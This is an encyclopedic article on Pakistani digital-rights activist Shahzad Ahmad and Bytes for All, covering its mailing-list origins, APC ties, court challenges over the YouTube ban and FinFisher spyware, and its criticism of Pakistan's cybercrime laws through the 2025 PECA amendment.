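# Shahzad Ahmad and Bytes for All, Pakistan

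## From a South Asian mailing list to an organisation in Pakistan

Shahzad Ahmad is a Pakistani activist who, as country director, heads Bytes for All, Pakistan (B4A), a human rights organisation concerned with digital technology. He is best known for opposing internet censorship and surveillance. *The Doughty Street Advocacy Award winner Shahzad Ahmad* (2014), a notice by the free-speech group Index on Censorship of a prize it had just given him, describes him as one of the leading voices against online censorship in Pakistan. He came to that work from a less confrontational field, through a network that other people had started.

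The field was ICT for development (ICT4D), the use of information and communication technologies to reduce poverty and improve health, education and government. Projects around 2000 included a Hindi website where soybean farmers looked up market prices and the weather, and software that taught adults to read. People in the field often argued about whether such projects worked beyond the villages where they were piloted.

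The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) and Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a series of reports it co-publishes, also recur throughout Ahmad's career. APC, which dates from 1990, is an international network of civil society organisations that works on the internet and social justice. Its members were often the first to offer email in their countries. According to APC's *Progress Report 2004-2008* (2009), it had 52 members in 37 countries at the end of 2008, most of them in the developing world. It had no headquarters, and its small staff worked together online. Local organisations write the country chapters in GISWatch. The first edition came out in 2007, and APC remarked that many contributors had never before written down their analysis of their own country's technology policy.

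### The Bytesforall network

Frederick Noronha, a freelance journalist in Goa, India, and Partha Pratim Sarker (spelled Sarkar in some documents), a web developer in Dhaka, Bangladesh, founded the Bytesforall network in 1999. Ahmad did not found the regional network. APC and the network's chapter Bytesforall Bangladesh both credit only Noronha and Sarker.

Bytes for All began as an email newsletter. *bYtES For aLL ISSUE #3 OCTOBER 1999* (Noronha, 1999) announced a new website and promised to make computing "friendly to the needs of the millions". Its short, practical items described a project to supply local information to five villages near Pondicherry, and booths in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar where a three-minute video email would cost 15 rupees. Another item passed on a Pakistani working group's call for new freedom of information laws. Most items ended with a link or an address so that readers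 could contact the people involved.

A year later, Noronha (2000) was still describing a "voluntary, unfunded venture" in *bYtES For aLL*. Seven volunteers ran it from Goa, Dhaka, Karachi, Mumbai, Dortmund and Chicago, and anyone could circulate the newsletter if they left it intact. The lead story that month was about the Simputer, a cheap handheld computer that Indian engineers had designed for people who could not read.

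The founders' argument was more political than this cheerful mix suggests. Noronha and Sarkar (2001) wrote that "A modem costs more than a cow" in *bytes for all*, a statement for the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian digital art competition that gave the project an honorary mention. In the full text of *Bytes for All*, they blamed the price of legal software, heavy taxes on satellite terminals and governments that treated information as state property. They thought the same technology could be used to challenge those arrangements. The mainstream press saw little business sense in covering such experiments, so the newsletter would cover them.

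Noronha and Sarker told APC that the region was "bitterly divided over the issues of sovereignty and security" and that its civil societies were poorly connected as a result. A mailing list could bypass some of these divisions. Noronha (2001) reported that volunteers in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan compiled web resources in response to the Gujarat earthquake of January 2001.

The network later split into country chapters because, according to Bytesforall Bangladesh, the countries of South Asia had different priorities. The split had no founding act and seems to have been gradual. By the end of 2006, APC was listing Bytes For All (Bangladesh) and Bytes For All (Pakistan) as separate participants in one of its projects. The following October, however, APC's *Organisational Profile* (2007) still listed a single member under "South Asia", with a footnote about projects in the two countries.

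### Ahmad's arrival, and APC's unusual new member

Pakistanis had been involved almost from the start. The anniversary issue of July 2000 names a Zubair in Karachi. By April 2001, Zubair was in Islamabad and a Zunaira had joined from Karachi, according to the volunteer list in Pambazuka News (2001). Ahmad does not appear on either list.

His earliest dated appearance is as the editor of the network's monthly discussion summary for November 2004, which he signed from "Bytes for All, Pakistan". APC's news service had agreed to republish these summaries. The longest item concerned an interview with Ashok Jhunjhunwala, an Indian professor of telecommunications, who believed that internet kiosks, cash machines and medical diagnostic kits could help to double the economic output of rural India within eight to ten years. Most members liked his ideas, but many distrusted his optimism. They replied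 that technology was still troublesome, and that making it work in villages would require a thorough reordering of social life that no formula could predict. A member who had visited computer centres in Brazilian slums said their benefits were very hard to assess. Members also discussed free software and an agreement on internet standards that the Pakistani and Nepali associations of internet providers had signed. Ahmad passed on a compliment from a reader in Ghana with the words "Well Done Team!", which suggests that he already belonged to the team.

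Ahmad was not the first to do this job. One item in his digest refers to a summary of the August 2004 discussions that Zunaira Durrani, another Pakistani member, had sent to a development website. She is very probably the Zunaira of 2001. So Ahmad joined an existing Pakistani group at some point before the end of 2004. It is less clear who turned that group into an organisation. The public profiles of B4A name no founder, and Ahmad should not be called the founder by default.

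Bytes for All probably joined APC at the end of 2004, though some accounts give 2005. The announcement of its admission is undated, but the introduction to the November 2004 digest already describes it as APC's newest member, and the digest lists conferences in December 2004 as upcoming.

APC offered Bytes for All an honorary membership for one year. Most of APC's members were established organisations, while Bytes for All was a mailing list of about a thousand people, staffed by volunteers. Its coordinators told their readers that it had seemed "near-impossible" to persuade any international body that a volunteer-based electronic network could be a legitimate entity, and that APC was the first to accept them as they were. APC admitted the network because South Asia held 23% of the world's population but less than 1% of its internet users, and because Karen Higgs, who convened the membership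 committee, expected it to bring in knowledge and debate from the region. Bytes for All was still one of APC's 49 members in October 2007, with no mention of honorary status.

No reliable source gives Ahmad's education or his jobs before this. His biography from Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian forum on internet policy, calls him a development communications expert and an internet governance fellow of Diplo, a foundation that trains people in the subject. It lists his later seat on APC's board, but no degree or previous employer. "I'm not a techie, I'm an activist," he says in The Irish Times' *Technology highlighted as tool of social emancipation*.

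### The Pakistan ICT Policy Monitor

APC membership brought access to meetings and small amounts of money. In 2005 APC paid for a B4A representative to attend the Tunis session of the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part United Nations summit on who benefits from the internet and who runs it. Ahmad recalls the trip in APC's progress report, without naming the representative, and dates the trust between the two organisations to it.

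APC gave its members seed funding to set up national "ICT policy monitors", websites that tracked a government's plans for telecoms and the internet and suggested how citizens might influence them. Eleven members began in 2004, and B4A was among seven more that had joined by 2006. Its monitor, the Pakistan ICT Policy Monitor Network, combined a website with an email discussion group. Pakistan then had an IT policy from 2000 and an action plan that the government had largely failed to carry out. Ahmad thought this helped the network because it left an obvious gap to campaign about.

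Ahmad writes that the network was the first in Pakistan's history to connect civil rights organisations to ICT policy, and that it won civil society a place on the advisory board for .pk, the country's internet domain. He also credits it with attracting grants for work on censorship, privacy, surveillance and gender. He was writing as a grantee in his funder's report, and nobody else in that report confirms these claims. The size of the network is better documented. Ahmad counted 252 members in the report, which APC published in July 2009. That November the group applied to join the user community of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and *Staff Due Dilligence* (Ullrich, 2009) recorded 265 members. By the group's own estimate, 55% came from civil society, research, academia and journalism, 25% from business and 15% from government, with a few foreign observers. Membership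 was free, and the group relied on voluntary support, sponsorship and paid research. Heidi Ullrich, the ICANN employee who filled in the form, took most of this from the application, though she found the discussion forums active. The leader she wrote about was Fouad Bajwa, another Pakistani specialist in internet governance, so Ahmad was evidently not running the network alone.

One early project shows Ahmad trying to influence policy without confrontation. APC announced that Bytes for All would review Pakistan's IT policy and action plan from a civil society perspective, and quoted Ahmad "in early March" on the need to make the documents more "people friendly". The announcement has no year, but it places the policy of 2000 within "the last seven years", which points to 2007, and B4A used nearly the same phrase in a GISWatch chapter of that year. Bytes for All planned to consult the associations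 of software houses and internet providers, bring in lawyers, and then submit the findings to the government. Ahmad later mentioned a grant for such a review but did not say what the government did with the result.

Also in 2007, B4A translated APC's Internet Rights Charter, a short statement of principles, into Urdu. Ahmad's reason was that the government did not publish even basic information about ICT policy in the national language, so most people could not join the debate.

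### What B4A cared about in 2007 and 2008

Bytes for All's *Pakistan*, the country chapter in the first GISWatch, is the best evidence of the organisation's early interests. B4A wrote only part of it and otherwise acted as a convenor, much as the mailing list had. A small team from the Policy Monitor chose the topics and handed each to a group that knew it well. The Centre for Peace and Development Initiative covered access to information, Internews Pakistan covered community radio, and the Free and Open Source Software Foundation of Pakistan covered free software, which anyone may use, copy and alter.

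The section on access to information deals with law more than the other two do. Pakistan had passed a Freedom of Information Ordinance in 2002, but it covered only federal departments and allowed so many exceptions that few records were open. Rules issued in 2004 added high fees and strict forms. The Supreme Court had ruled that Article 19 of the constitution, which protects free speech, includes a right to information, but the government had declined to mention this in the ordinance.

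The complaint about radio was that the regulator sold licences to the highest bidder, which kept community groups out. The state had given up its broadcasting monopoly in 2002, and dozens of private FM stations had followed. Clerics near the Afghan border were broadcasting from illegal portable transmitters, and some had stirred up violence that killed about 25 people in 2006. Internews argued that cheap non-profit licences would serve those areas better than police raids. The case for free software was based on cost and language. About 82% of the software in use was pirated, fewer than one in ten Pakistanis spoke English, and free programs could run in Urdu on refurbished computers.

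B4A said that ICT4D in Pakistan was "at a nascent stage", with no grassroots project that others could copy, and that the country lagged behind Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

Online censorship was not among the three topics. This is a little surprising, because Ahmad, in *My story*, dates the organisation's interest in internet freedom to 2006, when Pakistan first blocked websites. The change was probably slower than he remembers. It is easier to see a year later, in Bytes for All's *Pakistan* chapter for GISWatch 2008. Most of the chapter is about access, the theme of that edition. It reports that 89 million Pakistanis had mobile phones, but there were only 150,000 broadband connections, and two thirds of the population lived in the countryside with little to read online in their own languages. But the introduction warns that censorship and surveillance in the name of national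 security were rising "even in the new democratic regime", and it calls some of the country's policies draconian.

### Three starting dates

Sources give at least three starting dates for B4A. ORGZine's *Fighting internet oppression in Pakistan*, a February 2011 interview with Ahmad, gives 1999, the year the regional network began. Devex's *Bytes for All (B4A)*, a profile on a website for the aid industry, gives 2003 as the year the Pakistani organisation started work. That is plausible, although the earliest document with Ahmad's name on it is from late 2004. PakNGOs, a directory of Pakistani charities, repeats the 2003 date but lists 2009 under "Established in".

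The directory is not a careful source. It files B4A under disaster relief and gives its head office in Lahore a telephone number with Islamabad's dialling code. Still, the group could have registered in 2009, though this is a guess. B4A had no separate entry in APC's membership list in late 2007, and a volunteer group that was starting to win grants would have needed legal standing before long. The Devex profile describes B4A as "legally registered" without giving a date, a number or the name of a law, and no registration certificate has surfaced.

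The sources give only an outline of B4A's later growth. ICANN's form places the Policy Monitor in Lahore in 2009, while the Devex profile puts B4A's headquarters in Islamabad. Ahmad was "Pakistan coordinator" in the 2011 interview and country director by the time he spoke to The Irish Times. B4A's work had also widened. Take Back the Tech, a campaign that uses digital tools to oppose violence towards women, lists B4A projects on privacy, free expression, open government and digital security for human rights defenders, as well as development, its older interest. None of these profiles gives a budget or staff size. In 2011 Ahmad told ORGZine that B4A was a small team, often short of money and people. He said the shortage was the greatest problem when B4A wanted to challenge a law in court, which took more than occasional free help from lawyers.

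## Campaigns and court cases over censorship and surveillance

### The blocks of 2006

Ahmad dates B4A's interest in internet freedom to the website blocks of 2006, which followed an outcry over cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in a Danish newspaper. In an October 2013 article, he mistakenly calls the Danish cartoonist Westergaard Dutch and says the controversy led to "the first incident of online censorship in Pakistan". The blocks of 2006 were not the first. *Internet Filtering in Pakistan in 2006-2007*, from the OpenNet Initiative's study of censorship in many countries, describes two earlier orders. In January 2003 the government ordered a block on pornographic and blasphemous sites, and in March 2004 federal investigators told internet providers to block pornography. Neither order had much effect, which may be why Ahmad does not count them.

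The 2006 blocks were much more noticeable. On 28 February the main telephone company, Pakistan Telecommunication Company Limited (PTCL), issued an order to block a dozen web addresses that showed the cartoons. In March the Supreme Court told the government to block every site that carried them. It then extended this to all blasphemous content and told the government to find out how to deny access to it worldwide. One of the twelve sites was a blog on Blogspot, a free blogging service. PTCL could not block a single page, so it blocked the whole service, and thousands of unrelated blogs were inaccessible for most of the year. By April the PTA was also blocking political sites. The researchers could not open any of the sites they tried on independence or human rights in Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, although most pornography was still available.

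Ahmad told ORGZine in 2011 that the PTA routinely sent internet providers a list of addresses they had to block. Nobody first asked the site owners to take anything down. The PTA never gave its reasons, though the interior minister would talk vaguely about blasphemy or national security. This left the owners of blocked sites with very little to appeal against.

### The cybercrime bill and the Facebook ban

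Ahmad told the same magazine about two early successes, and he is the only source for B4A's part in either.

The first campaign was against a Cyber Crimes Bill that the government wanted to pass in 2007. In Ahmad's view, the bill encroached on basic civil liberties. Bytes for All and its partners lobbied against it, and he says the prime minister gave way and returned it for more consultation. But by 2009 the president had brought in cybercrime rules by ordinance, without consulting parliament. Bytes for All called them "extremely draconian" in that year's GISWatch chapter and wanted them repealed immediately. Parliament passed a permanent cybercrime law, PECA, in 2016.

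In 2010 the PTA blocked all of facebook.com because of a page it considered blasphemous. Ahmad says that B4A "helped challenge the injunction in high court" and got the site reopened, except for a few pages that the Lahore High Court still deemed blasphemous. An injunction is a court order, so a judge had presumably ordered the block. Ahmad does not say who filed the challenge, what the lawyers argued or how the government replied, and no judgment or court report naming B4A has turned up. B4A may well have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much.

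Ahmad wanted more cases of this kind. He thought that Pakistan's higher courts were relatively independent and that B4A could win there and build up case law about the internet if it could overcome its shortage of money and lawyers. He was also encouraged by Article 19A, a recent addition to the constitution that guarantees access to information.

### The YouTube case

The government blocked YouTube on 17 September 2012 because it carried the trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film that had caused outrage in many countries. In January 2013 B4A petitioned the Lahore High Court to reopen the site and to declare this kind of blocking unconstitutional. Its lawyer, Yasser Latif Hamdani, worked without a fee.

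B4A relied mainly on Article 19 of the constitution, which guarantees free expression, and on Article 19A. APC, which backed the petition, reported that B4A also objected to mobile network shutdowns and to spying tools that, it alleged, gave junior officials access to people's email. B4A argued that Pakistan had no need to cut off a service that people used for education and trade, since other countries blocked individual pages instead. At a hearing on 12 April 2013, officials replied that B4A should have complained to the ministry and the PTA before going to court, and called parts of the petition "treasonous". The judge disagreed and confirmed that citizens could take a complaint to whichever authority they thought relevant.

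The government's more serious defence was that it had no technical means of blocking only the film. On 4 July, according to The Express Tribune (2013), Justice Mansoor Ali Shah refused to temporarily restore access to YouTube. He had officials, B4A and independent engineers meet to work out what the state could block.

Their findings appear in the Lahore High Court's order of 25 July, *Bytes for all Versus Federation of Pakistan, etc* (2013). On an unencrypted connection, a provider can see which page a user requests, so staff could block copies of the film by hand once somebody found them. On an encrypted connection, the provider cannot see the page, and no system in Pakistan could block the film there without disrupting other encrypted traffic. Automatic blocking was also impossible, because no company sold a list of blasphemous pages and countries did not agree on what blasphemy was. If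 YouTube reopened, some copies would get through, and new ones might appear daily.

The ministry also handed over a letter from Google, which owns YouTube. Google had placed a warning in front of the film and pointed out that Bangladesh had lifted its ban on that basis. It would not promise a local version of YouTube for Pakistan, and first wanted legislation to protect platforms from liability for what their users post.

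Shah sharply criticized the ban, saying that even schoolchildren could get around it and that at best it passed for "a political statement to appease the uninformed segment of our society". He thought Pakistanis should regulate their own viewing at home, but he also called the matter a policy issue for the government and summoned the minister to explain its position. His reasoning was practical, and the order does not decide whether the ban violated Article 19, the question B4A had brought to court.

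The case then slowed down. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group working with B4A, reported in *Update on Bytes for All Censorship and Surveillance Cases* (2013) that the court had decided in November 2013 to move the case to a larger bench, and that B4A saw this as a sign that the judges took it seriously. By March 2014 the minister had failed to appear four times, Citizen Lab reported in *Updates on Bytes for All and the "YouTube Case"*.

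Meanwhile the government had changed its explanation for the block. Farieha Aziz, a journalist and campaigner who had advised the court as an independent expert, writes in *YouTube ban* (2016) that the government's counsel first told the court in writing that a committee of several ministries had ordered it. Later the government said it was obeying the Supreme Court. According to Hamdani in Media Defence's *A win*, the Supreme Court had ordered the film removed from YouTube and other websites on 17 September 2012. It did so in an unrelated case about obscenity in the media, after another lawyer asked it to act against the film. Hamdani, Aziz and Shah all read the order as applying to the film and not to YouTube as a whole.

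It still stopped the case. On 13 May 2014 Shah and a second judge told B4A to ask the Supreme Court what its order meant, and adjourned until B4A had an answer. Hamdani pressed for a decision. Shah replied that the ban frustrated many people but that the Supreme Court's order made a decision impossible, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube case in court* (2014). But the judges favoured B4A's side on the substance. In a passage Aziz quotes, they called full access to YouTube with a warning page "the most feasible option that requires consideration".

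B4A's supporters overstated the verdict. The title of Media Defence's *Pakistan High Court orders YouTube unblocked* is wrong, though the text explains that the site would stay blocked. Ahmad called the verdict "an important step for the global digital rights movement" in Global Voices' *Pakistan High Court Demands Unblocking of YouTube* (2014). Four months later, Ashraf (2014) wrote more accurately in *Ban in place* that the court had "refrained from issuing an order".

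Tanveer (2014) reported in *Supreme Court to be consulted on YouTube ban* that five days after the hearing, B4A was still waiting for the written order before going to the Supreme Court. There is no sign that it ever obtained a clarification. The National Assembly and a Senate committee had both voted unanimously to lift the ban, and the ministry could have sought a clarification itself, but it preferred to wait for a version of YouTube it had some control over.

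Google launched a local version of YouTube for Pakistan in January 2016, and on 18 January the PTA told providers to unblock the site after more than three years, according to DW's *Pakistan lifts YouTube ban* (2016). The ministry said that the PTA could now use an online form to request restrictions, and that Google would restrict the material for users in Pakistan. The PTA also claimed that Google had "promised" to remove whatever it found offensive. Bytes for All distrusted the deal and, with APC, demanded to know what the government and Google had agreed.

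Ahmad has said that the case taught lawyers and judges how online censorship works. The July 2013 order supports this, at least for Shah, who had to learn the subject in some detail. Ahmad also believes that the government blocked YouTube to control the news, because citizens used it to publish evidence of abuses by police and border guards. The court made no such finding, and when Shah called the ban political, he meant that it was a gesture to the public.

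The precedent may even have helped the other side. According to a commentary from the law school at LUMS, a university in Lahore, a later Pakistani judgment on the state's duty to act against offences to religious feeling cited a "Bytes for All" ruling, presumably the one in the YouTube case, and repeated its directions.

The litigation also made B4A a target. The group told Ashraf that pro-government publications had accused it of being an agent of the West, and that someone at a hearing had called its members followers of the "Protocols of the Elders of Zion", an antisemitic forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world. B4A found this "amusing and sad at the same time".

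### Help from the Media Legal Defence Initiative

The Media Legal Defence Initiative (MLDI), now called Media Defence, is a London organisation that helps journalists and independent media defend their rights in court. Ahmad wrote of its role in the YouTube case, "They have not given us money, they have given us expertise." MLDI advised B4A on how to argue the case and which earlier judgments to cite. According to Media Defence's *YouTube*, MLDI helped move the argument away from Pakistan's blasphemy laws and towards the constitution. This was probably its most useful contribution, since a defence of the film itself would have been dangerous and very hard to win. MLDI and B4A also asked the United Nations expert on freedom of expression to intervene urgently.

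Accounts differ on when MLDI became involved. APC wrote that B4A and MLDI filed the petition together. Media Defence says that B4A filed it with Hamdani and that Ahmad asked for help after repeated delays, because "I knew we didn't have the capacity to fight the case alone". The court's order names only B4A as petitioner. MLDI was involved by April 2013.

Ahmad valued the protection as much as the legal advice. He wrote that people all over the world would now stand up for him if anything happened. After the May 2014 hearing, he expected the ban to end within the year, but it did not.

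### The FinFisher suit

B4A's second case in Lahore concerned surveillance with FinFisher, spyware that its makers sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. FinFisher can read messages on an infected computer and listen through the computer's microphone. On 30 April 2013, Citizen Lab reported signs of FinFisher in 36 countries, including Pakistan, where it found a control server on PTCL's network.

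B4A petitioned the Lahore High Court within two weeks, again with Hamdani as counsel. Its main argument was the right to privacy. The Express Tribune reported Ahmad's claim that FinFisher was being used to monitor citizens. According to Global Voices' *Advocates Challenge Use of FinFisher Surveillance Software in Pakistan* (2013), B4A wanted to know who had authorised the software and why, and asked the court to order an immediate halt to its use.

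At the first hearing in the case, on 13 May, the court ordered the PTA to investigate and report by 24 June, according to Citizen Lab's *Bytes for All Petitions Pakistani Court on Presence of Surveillance Software* (2013). The PTA did not deliver the report. In November B4A began contempt proceedings because the government had not appeared in court. In a statement carried by IFEX, a network of free expression groups, B4A complained that by August 2014 the court had scheduled six hearings and had cancelled or failed to reach the case each time. No later hearing or judgment is on record.

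The suit established very little about surveillance in Pakistan. Citizen Lab had located a server, but its location did not prove who operated it. B4A admitted in its statement that it did not know and that a foreign government might be responsible. It still considered the case more important than the one over YouTube, because people can get around censorship but "loss of privacy is always permanent".

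### A complaint against Britain

In January 2014 B4A also went to court abroad, joining a challenge to mass surveillance by British intelligence agencies. Privacy International, a British campaign group, had started the case after the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance. B4A complained in particular that British surveillance disproportionately harmed people outside Britain, according to Privacy International's *Pakistan-Based Human Rights Group Files Complaint Against United Kingdom Over Mass Surveillance*.

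Bytes for All was the fifth claimant in *Liberty/Privacy No 2* (2014), a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence services. The claimants relied mainly on the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government would neither confirm nor deny most of what Edward Snowden had revealed, so the judges assumed the allegations were true and considered whether such surveillance would be legal. Bytes for All therefore did not have to prove that anyone had read its messages.

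The tribunal decided that bulk interception, the mass collection of internet traffic from cables, was lawful in principle. But it found that Britain had broken the law by keeping secret its rules on sharing intelligence with the United States. B4A and nine other organisations took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2015, as Privacy International's *Q&A* recounts.

In the final judgment, on 25 May 2021, all 17 judges found that the British system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021). A minister had approved the interception warrants when an independent body should have, and the rules on search terms were too loose. But the court did not forbid bulk interception, and by 12 votes to 5 it accepted the rules for requesting intelligence from foreign governments. The ruling covered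 only a law from 2000 that Britain had already replaced. The judgment is still the clearest court victory in which B4A took part, although B4A was one of many applicants and British organisations led the case.

### The Index award

Ahmad won the Doughty Street Advocacy Award in London on 20 March 2014. Index on Censorship's *Index Freedom of Expression Awards 2014 winners* (2014) cites his two Lahore cases against the government as the reason. He had sued it over FinFisher and was suing it over YouTube. Neither case had reached a final judgment when he won.

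Ahmad accepted the award on behalf of other human rights defenders and thanked MLDI, APC, Citizen Lab and Privacy International, among others. In his speech, which Index on Censorship published, he said that activists were threatened both by the government and by violent right-wing groups, which tried to silence them while the state looked on. He said B4A was resisting the government's censorship and surveillance while depending on that government to protect its members' lives.

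## Research and public statements on internet law

Outside the courts, Ahmad has explained his views on internet law in interviews and press statements, most usefully in 2011, 2015 and 2025. B4A also published research during those years. Some of it supports what he told journalists, and some is awkward for him.

### A scarce and watched internet

In February 2011 Ahmad told ORGZine, the magazine of the British campaign Open Rights Group, that real internet access in Pakistan was "still but a dream". Most users lived in cities, and he blamed PTCL's monopoly on copper telephone lines for the lack of broadband elsewhere. He thought the mainstream media increasingly gave in to the powerful, so people who could get online went there for news. He cited the lynching of two teenage brothers in Sialkot, which the mainstream media covered only after someone posted a video on YouTube.

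The PTA had been a customer of Narus, an American company, since 2007, officially to catch telephone calls that avoided the licensed networks. Ahmad said the equipment actually monitored all communication in real time, but he offered no evidence for this in the interview. B4A had the same difficulty two years later with its FinFisher suit. He said bloggers and individuals were "generally not targeted", although he suspected tighter controls in Balochistan, where murders of journalists and political workers were increasing.

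Ahmad's figure of 4 million internet users, in a population of almost 180 million, is doubtful. The OpenNet Initiative had already cited estimates of 10.5 million users for 2005, from the International Telecommunication Union, and about 12 million for September 2006, from the website Internet World Stats. The number of users is very unlikely to have fallen by two thirds after that. Ahmad may have been counting subscriptions, which would give a much lower total because many people shared connections at cybercafés. His figure of fewer than a million broadband users is more plausible. *Pakistan on Open eGovernance Index* (Khan, 2017) reprints PTA figures of 900,648 broadband subscribers in 2009–10 and 1,491,491 a year later.

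### B4A's own studies

B4A tried to improve on this in 2014 by launching *Pakistan's Internet Landscape*, the first in a series of reports. The report, by Jahanzaib Haque, gives an overview of censorship, surveillance and the laws behind them. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Haque estimated that about 15% of the population was online, and that 15 million people used the internet on mobile phones alone. In a population of 180 million, 15% would be 27 million people, almost seven times Ahmad's figure from three years earlier.

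Haque found that the authorities were blocking websites more systematically than before, but still inconsistently and with little transparency. They mainly blocked material about the crisis in Balochistan and material that made politicians or the military look bad. He also worried about mobile network shutdowns, because phones offered the best chance of bringing more Pakistanis online. He reported that "most citizens" used proxy servers and similar tools to get around the blocks, but he presumably meant most internet users, since 85% of Pakistanis were offline. Dawn mentions no survey behind the claim.

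Asad Baig and Sadaf Khan wrote B4A's study of internet freedom, with advice from a lawyer, Kamran Arif. They adapted the APC-La Rue framework, a checklist that APC based on the work of Frank La Rue, a former United Nations expert on freedom of expression. They used it to compare how Pakistani law protects free speech with what happens in practice, especially online. The study was part of the baseline research for an APC project on internet rights in India, Malaysia and Pakistan. Such a checklist can expose gaps between a country's laws and its international commitments, but the answers depend on the judgement of the people who fill it in, and B4A was already campaigning on the same questions.

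Khan was also the lead author of B4A's 2017 assessment of open e-governance, or how far governments use technology to share information and let citizens take part. It was one of three Asian pilots for a planned global index. It covered five areas: how well government departments connect their services, the channels for public participation, digital inclusion, the use of technology by civil society (B4A's own sector), and the legal and political environment.

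Khan relied heavily on official statistics and press reports for the background. The PTA's count of broadband subscriptions rose from 3.8 million in 2013–14 to 41.5 million in February 2017, almost entirely because of mobile broadband. She doubted that all these people could use online public services. The last completed census, from 1998, had counted as literate anyone who could sign their name, and nobody had credible figures for digital literacy. She found some progress on openness, since three provinces had passed strong right to information laws, but she described an informal crackdown by the interior ministry on human rights organisations.

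The assessment needed better editing. Its title pages still include the placeholder "More acknowledgments come here". More seriously, Khan writes that PECA made illegal access to certain data a terrorism offence with a life sentence, but the maximum sentence in the act is fourteen years.

### The cybercrime bill of 2015

In 2014, Haque warned that radical religious groups were expanding online with impunity. He also called for new laws on illegal uses of the internet because he found the existing ones flawed and open to misuse. B4A published this call for cybercrime legislation about a year before it began to oppose the government's bill.

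The government presented the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill as a counter-terrorism measure. According to Dawn's *Electronic Crimes Bill 2015*, the interior ministry considered it a cornerstone of its plan to fight militants' activity online. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan Cybercrime Bill Threatens Rights* (2015) records that B4A and six other organisations sent members of parliament a joint statement against the bill on 20 April 2015. In 2011 Ahmad had described B4A as the only national organisation working on internet governance and rights, but two other Pakistani groups, Bolo Bhi and the Digital Rights Foundation, also signed the 2015 statement.

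Ahmad gave his own reasons six days later in Dawn's *Wanted* (2015). His first complaint was that the government debated important legislation "behind closed doors" and shut out the people it would affect. Privacy International's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill* makes the same complaint about the May 2015 version. This is weak confirmation, because Privacy International had also signed the joint statement and, according to Cyber Dialogue in 2014, had Ahmad on its advisory board.

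Ahmad wanted Pakistan to appoint privacy commissioners, as Canada, Australia and New Zealand had done. The government would pay for them, but they would answer to parliament. They would hear complaints from the public and identify any law enforcement agency that exceeded its powers. Ahmad thought this was necessary because the courts had no oversight, few lawyers understood the internet and most citizens did not know how they were losing their privacy. He also wanted the national human rights institution that the government had just announced to be able to handle complaints about cybercrime. He was sceptical of the institution because nobody knew who its members were and it had no jurisdiction over abuses by the security agencies.

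Ahmad also objected to the clause on hate speech. He agreed that sectarian organisations harassed Shias and Ahmadis, two religious minorities, online. But he expected the authorities to punish victims who answered back, while the harassers had powerful patrons. He wanted to leave incitement to violence to the existing penal code and to counter other hateful speech with more speech. That position is hard to reconcile with his call, elsewhere in the interview, for the government to carry out a June 2014 Supreme Court judgment on protecting minorities. By his account, the judgment included directions to bring people who spread hate on social media to court.

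He also warned that Western companies would not accept the bill's "draconian clauses" and would advise investors to stay away. There is little sign that this happened. In 2017, months after the bill became law, Khan described a growing technology industry, with new business incubators, mobile payments and online shops.

### PECA and the 2025 amendment

PECA received the president's assent in August 2016. It allowed the PTA to block anything it considered necessary to block in the interest of "the glory of Islam", national security, public order, decency or morality. Spreading information likely to advance religious or racial hatred carried up to seven years in prison. Investigators who feared that data might disappear could demand it without a warrant, but had to tell a court within 24 hours.

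The amendment of January 2025 went much further in regulating online speech. It made spreading "false and fake information" punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees, or both. The prosecution must show that the accused spread the information intentionally, that they knew or had "reason to believe" it was false, and that it was likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the amendment was vaguely worded and did not define false information.

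The amendment also moved the regulation of social media from the PTA to a new Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. The authority can require platforms to register and order them to remove material that is false, goes against "the ideology of Pakistan" or damages the reputation of judges, soldiers or members of parliament. The government appoints the chairperson and five of the eight other members, and the remaining three are officials. The government can also give the authority binding policy instructions. In urgent cases the chairperson can order a block alone, and the other members have 48 hours to ratify it.

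A new Social Media Protection Tribunal hears disputes over these decisions. Its three members are a journalist, a software engineer, and someone who is, has been or is qualified to be a High Court judge. The government appoints all three and can remove them for "inefficiency". Anyone who loses before the tribunal can appeal to the Supreme Court.

On 29 January 2025, FORUM-ASIA, a regional human rights network, and Bytes for All (2025) called for the immediate repeal of the amendment and of a second bill on digital identity and government data. Ahmad said in their statement that internet governance in Pakistan had been "inherently non-inclusive". He said successive governments had ignored the multistakeholder practice of the rest of the world and introduced repressive laws without consulting civil society, the media or the technology community. The statement's harshest language, including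 "blatant tools of repression", comes from FORUM-ASIA's director, not Ahmad.

Parts of the statement are inaccurate. It warns that the regulator would act "without any judicial oversight", but the amendment allows an appeal to the Supreme Court, though this may be out of reach for most people. It also warns that platforms would have to obey removal orders within 24 hours, but in the amendment's section on complaints about fake information, the 24-hour limit is the time the regulator has to rule on a complaint.

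Ahmad's demand for consultation hardly changed between 2015 and 2025, and in both years he or his organisation wanted someone outside the government to check its decisions. His preferred remedy shifted from the higher courts in 2011 to commissioners and a human rights institution in 2015. The 2025 press statement calls for repeal and a fresh consultation but proposes no new institution, perhaps because it is short. Ahmad had earlier said that individuals were generally safe, but by 2025 he was putting his name to a warning about abducted journalists and jailed dissidents. Internet access, his first subject in 2011, was by then almost absent, except where the state slowed or cut the connection.

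### The government's case, and a test of the objections

The best test of these objections is a February 2026 report by Jasmine Hoti Azeem for the National Commission for Human Rights, a state body. Ahmad was sceptical about the commission in 2015 and thought it was a product of the counter-terrorism plan, but the act that set it up dates from 2012. Azeem drew on answers from the information ministry and consultations with critics. Her report is not entirely independent of B4A's circle, because Bolo Bhi and the Digital Rights Foundation helped to collect and check the data.

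The information minister told the commission that the amendment was meant to fight misinformation and protect women and minorities in particular. He considered the Defamation Ordinance of 2002, under which people can claim compensation, too weak to deal with serious crimes on social media. The government also argued that the tribunals would speed up trials and that it was protecting the established media and licensed journalists from unregulated voices online.

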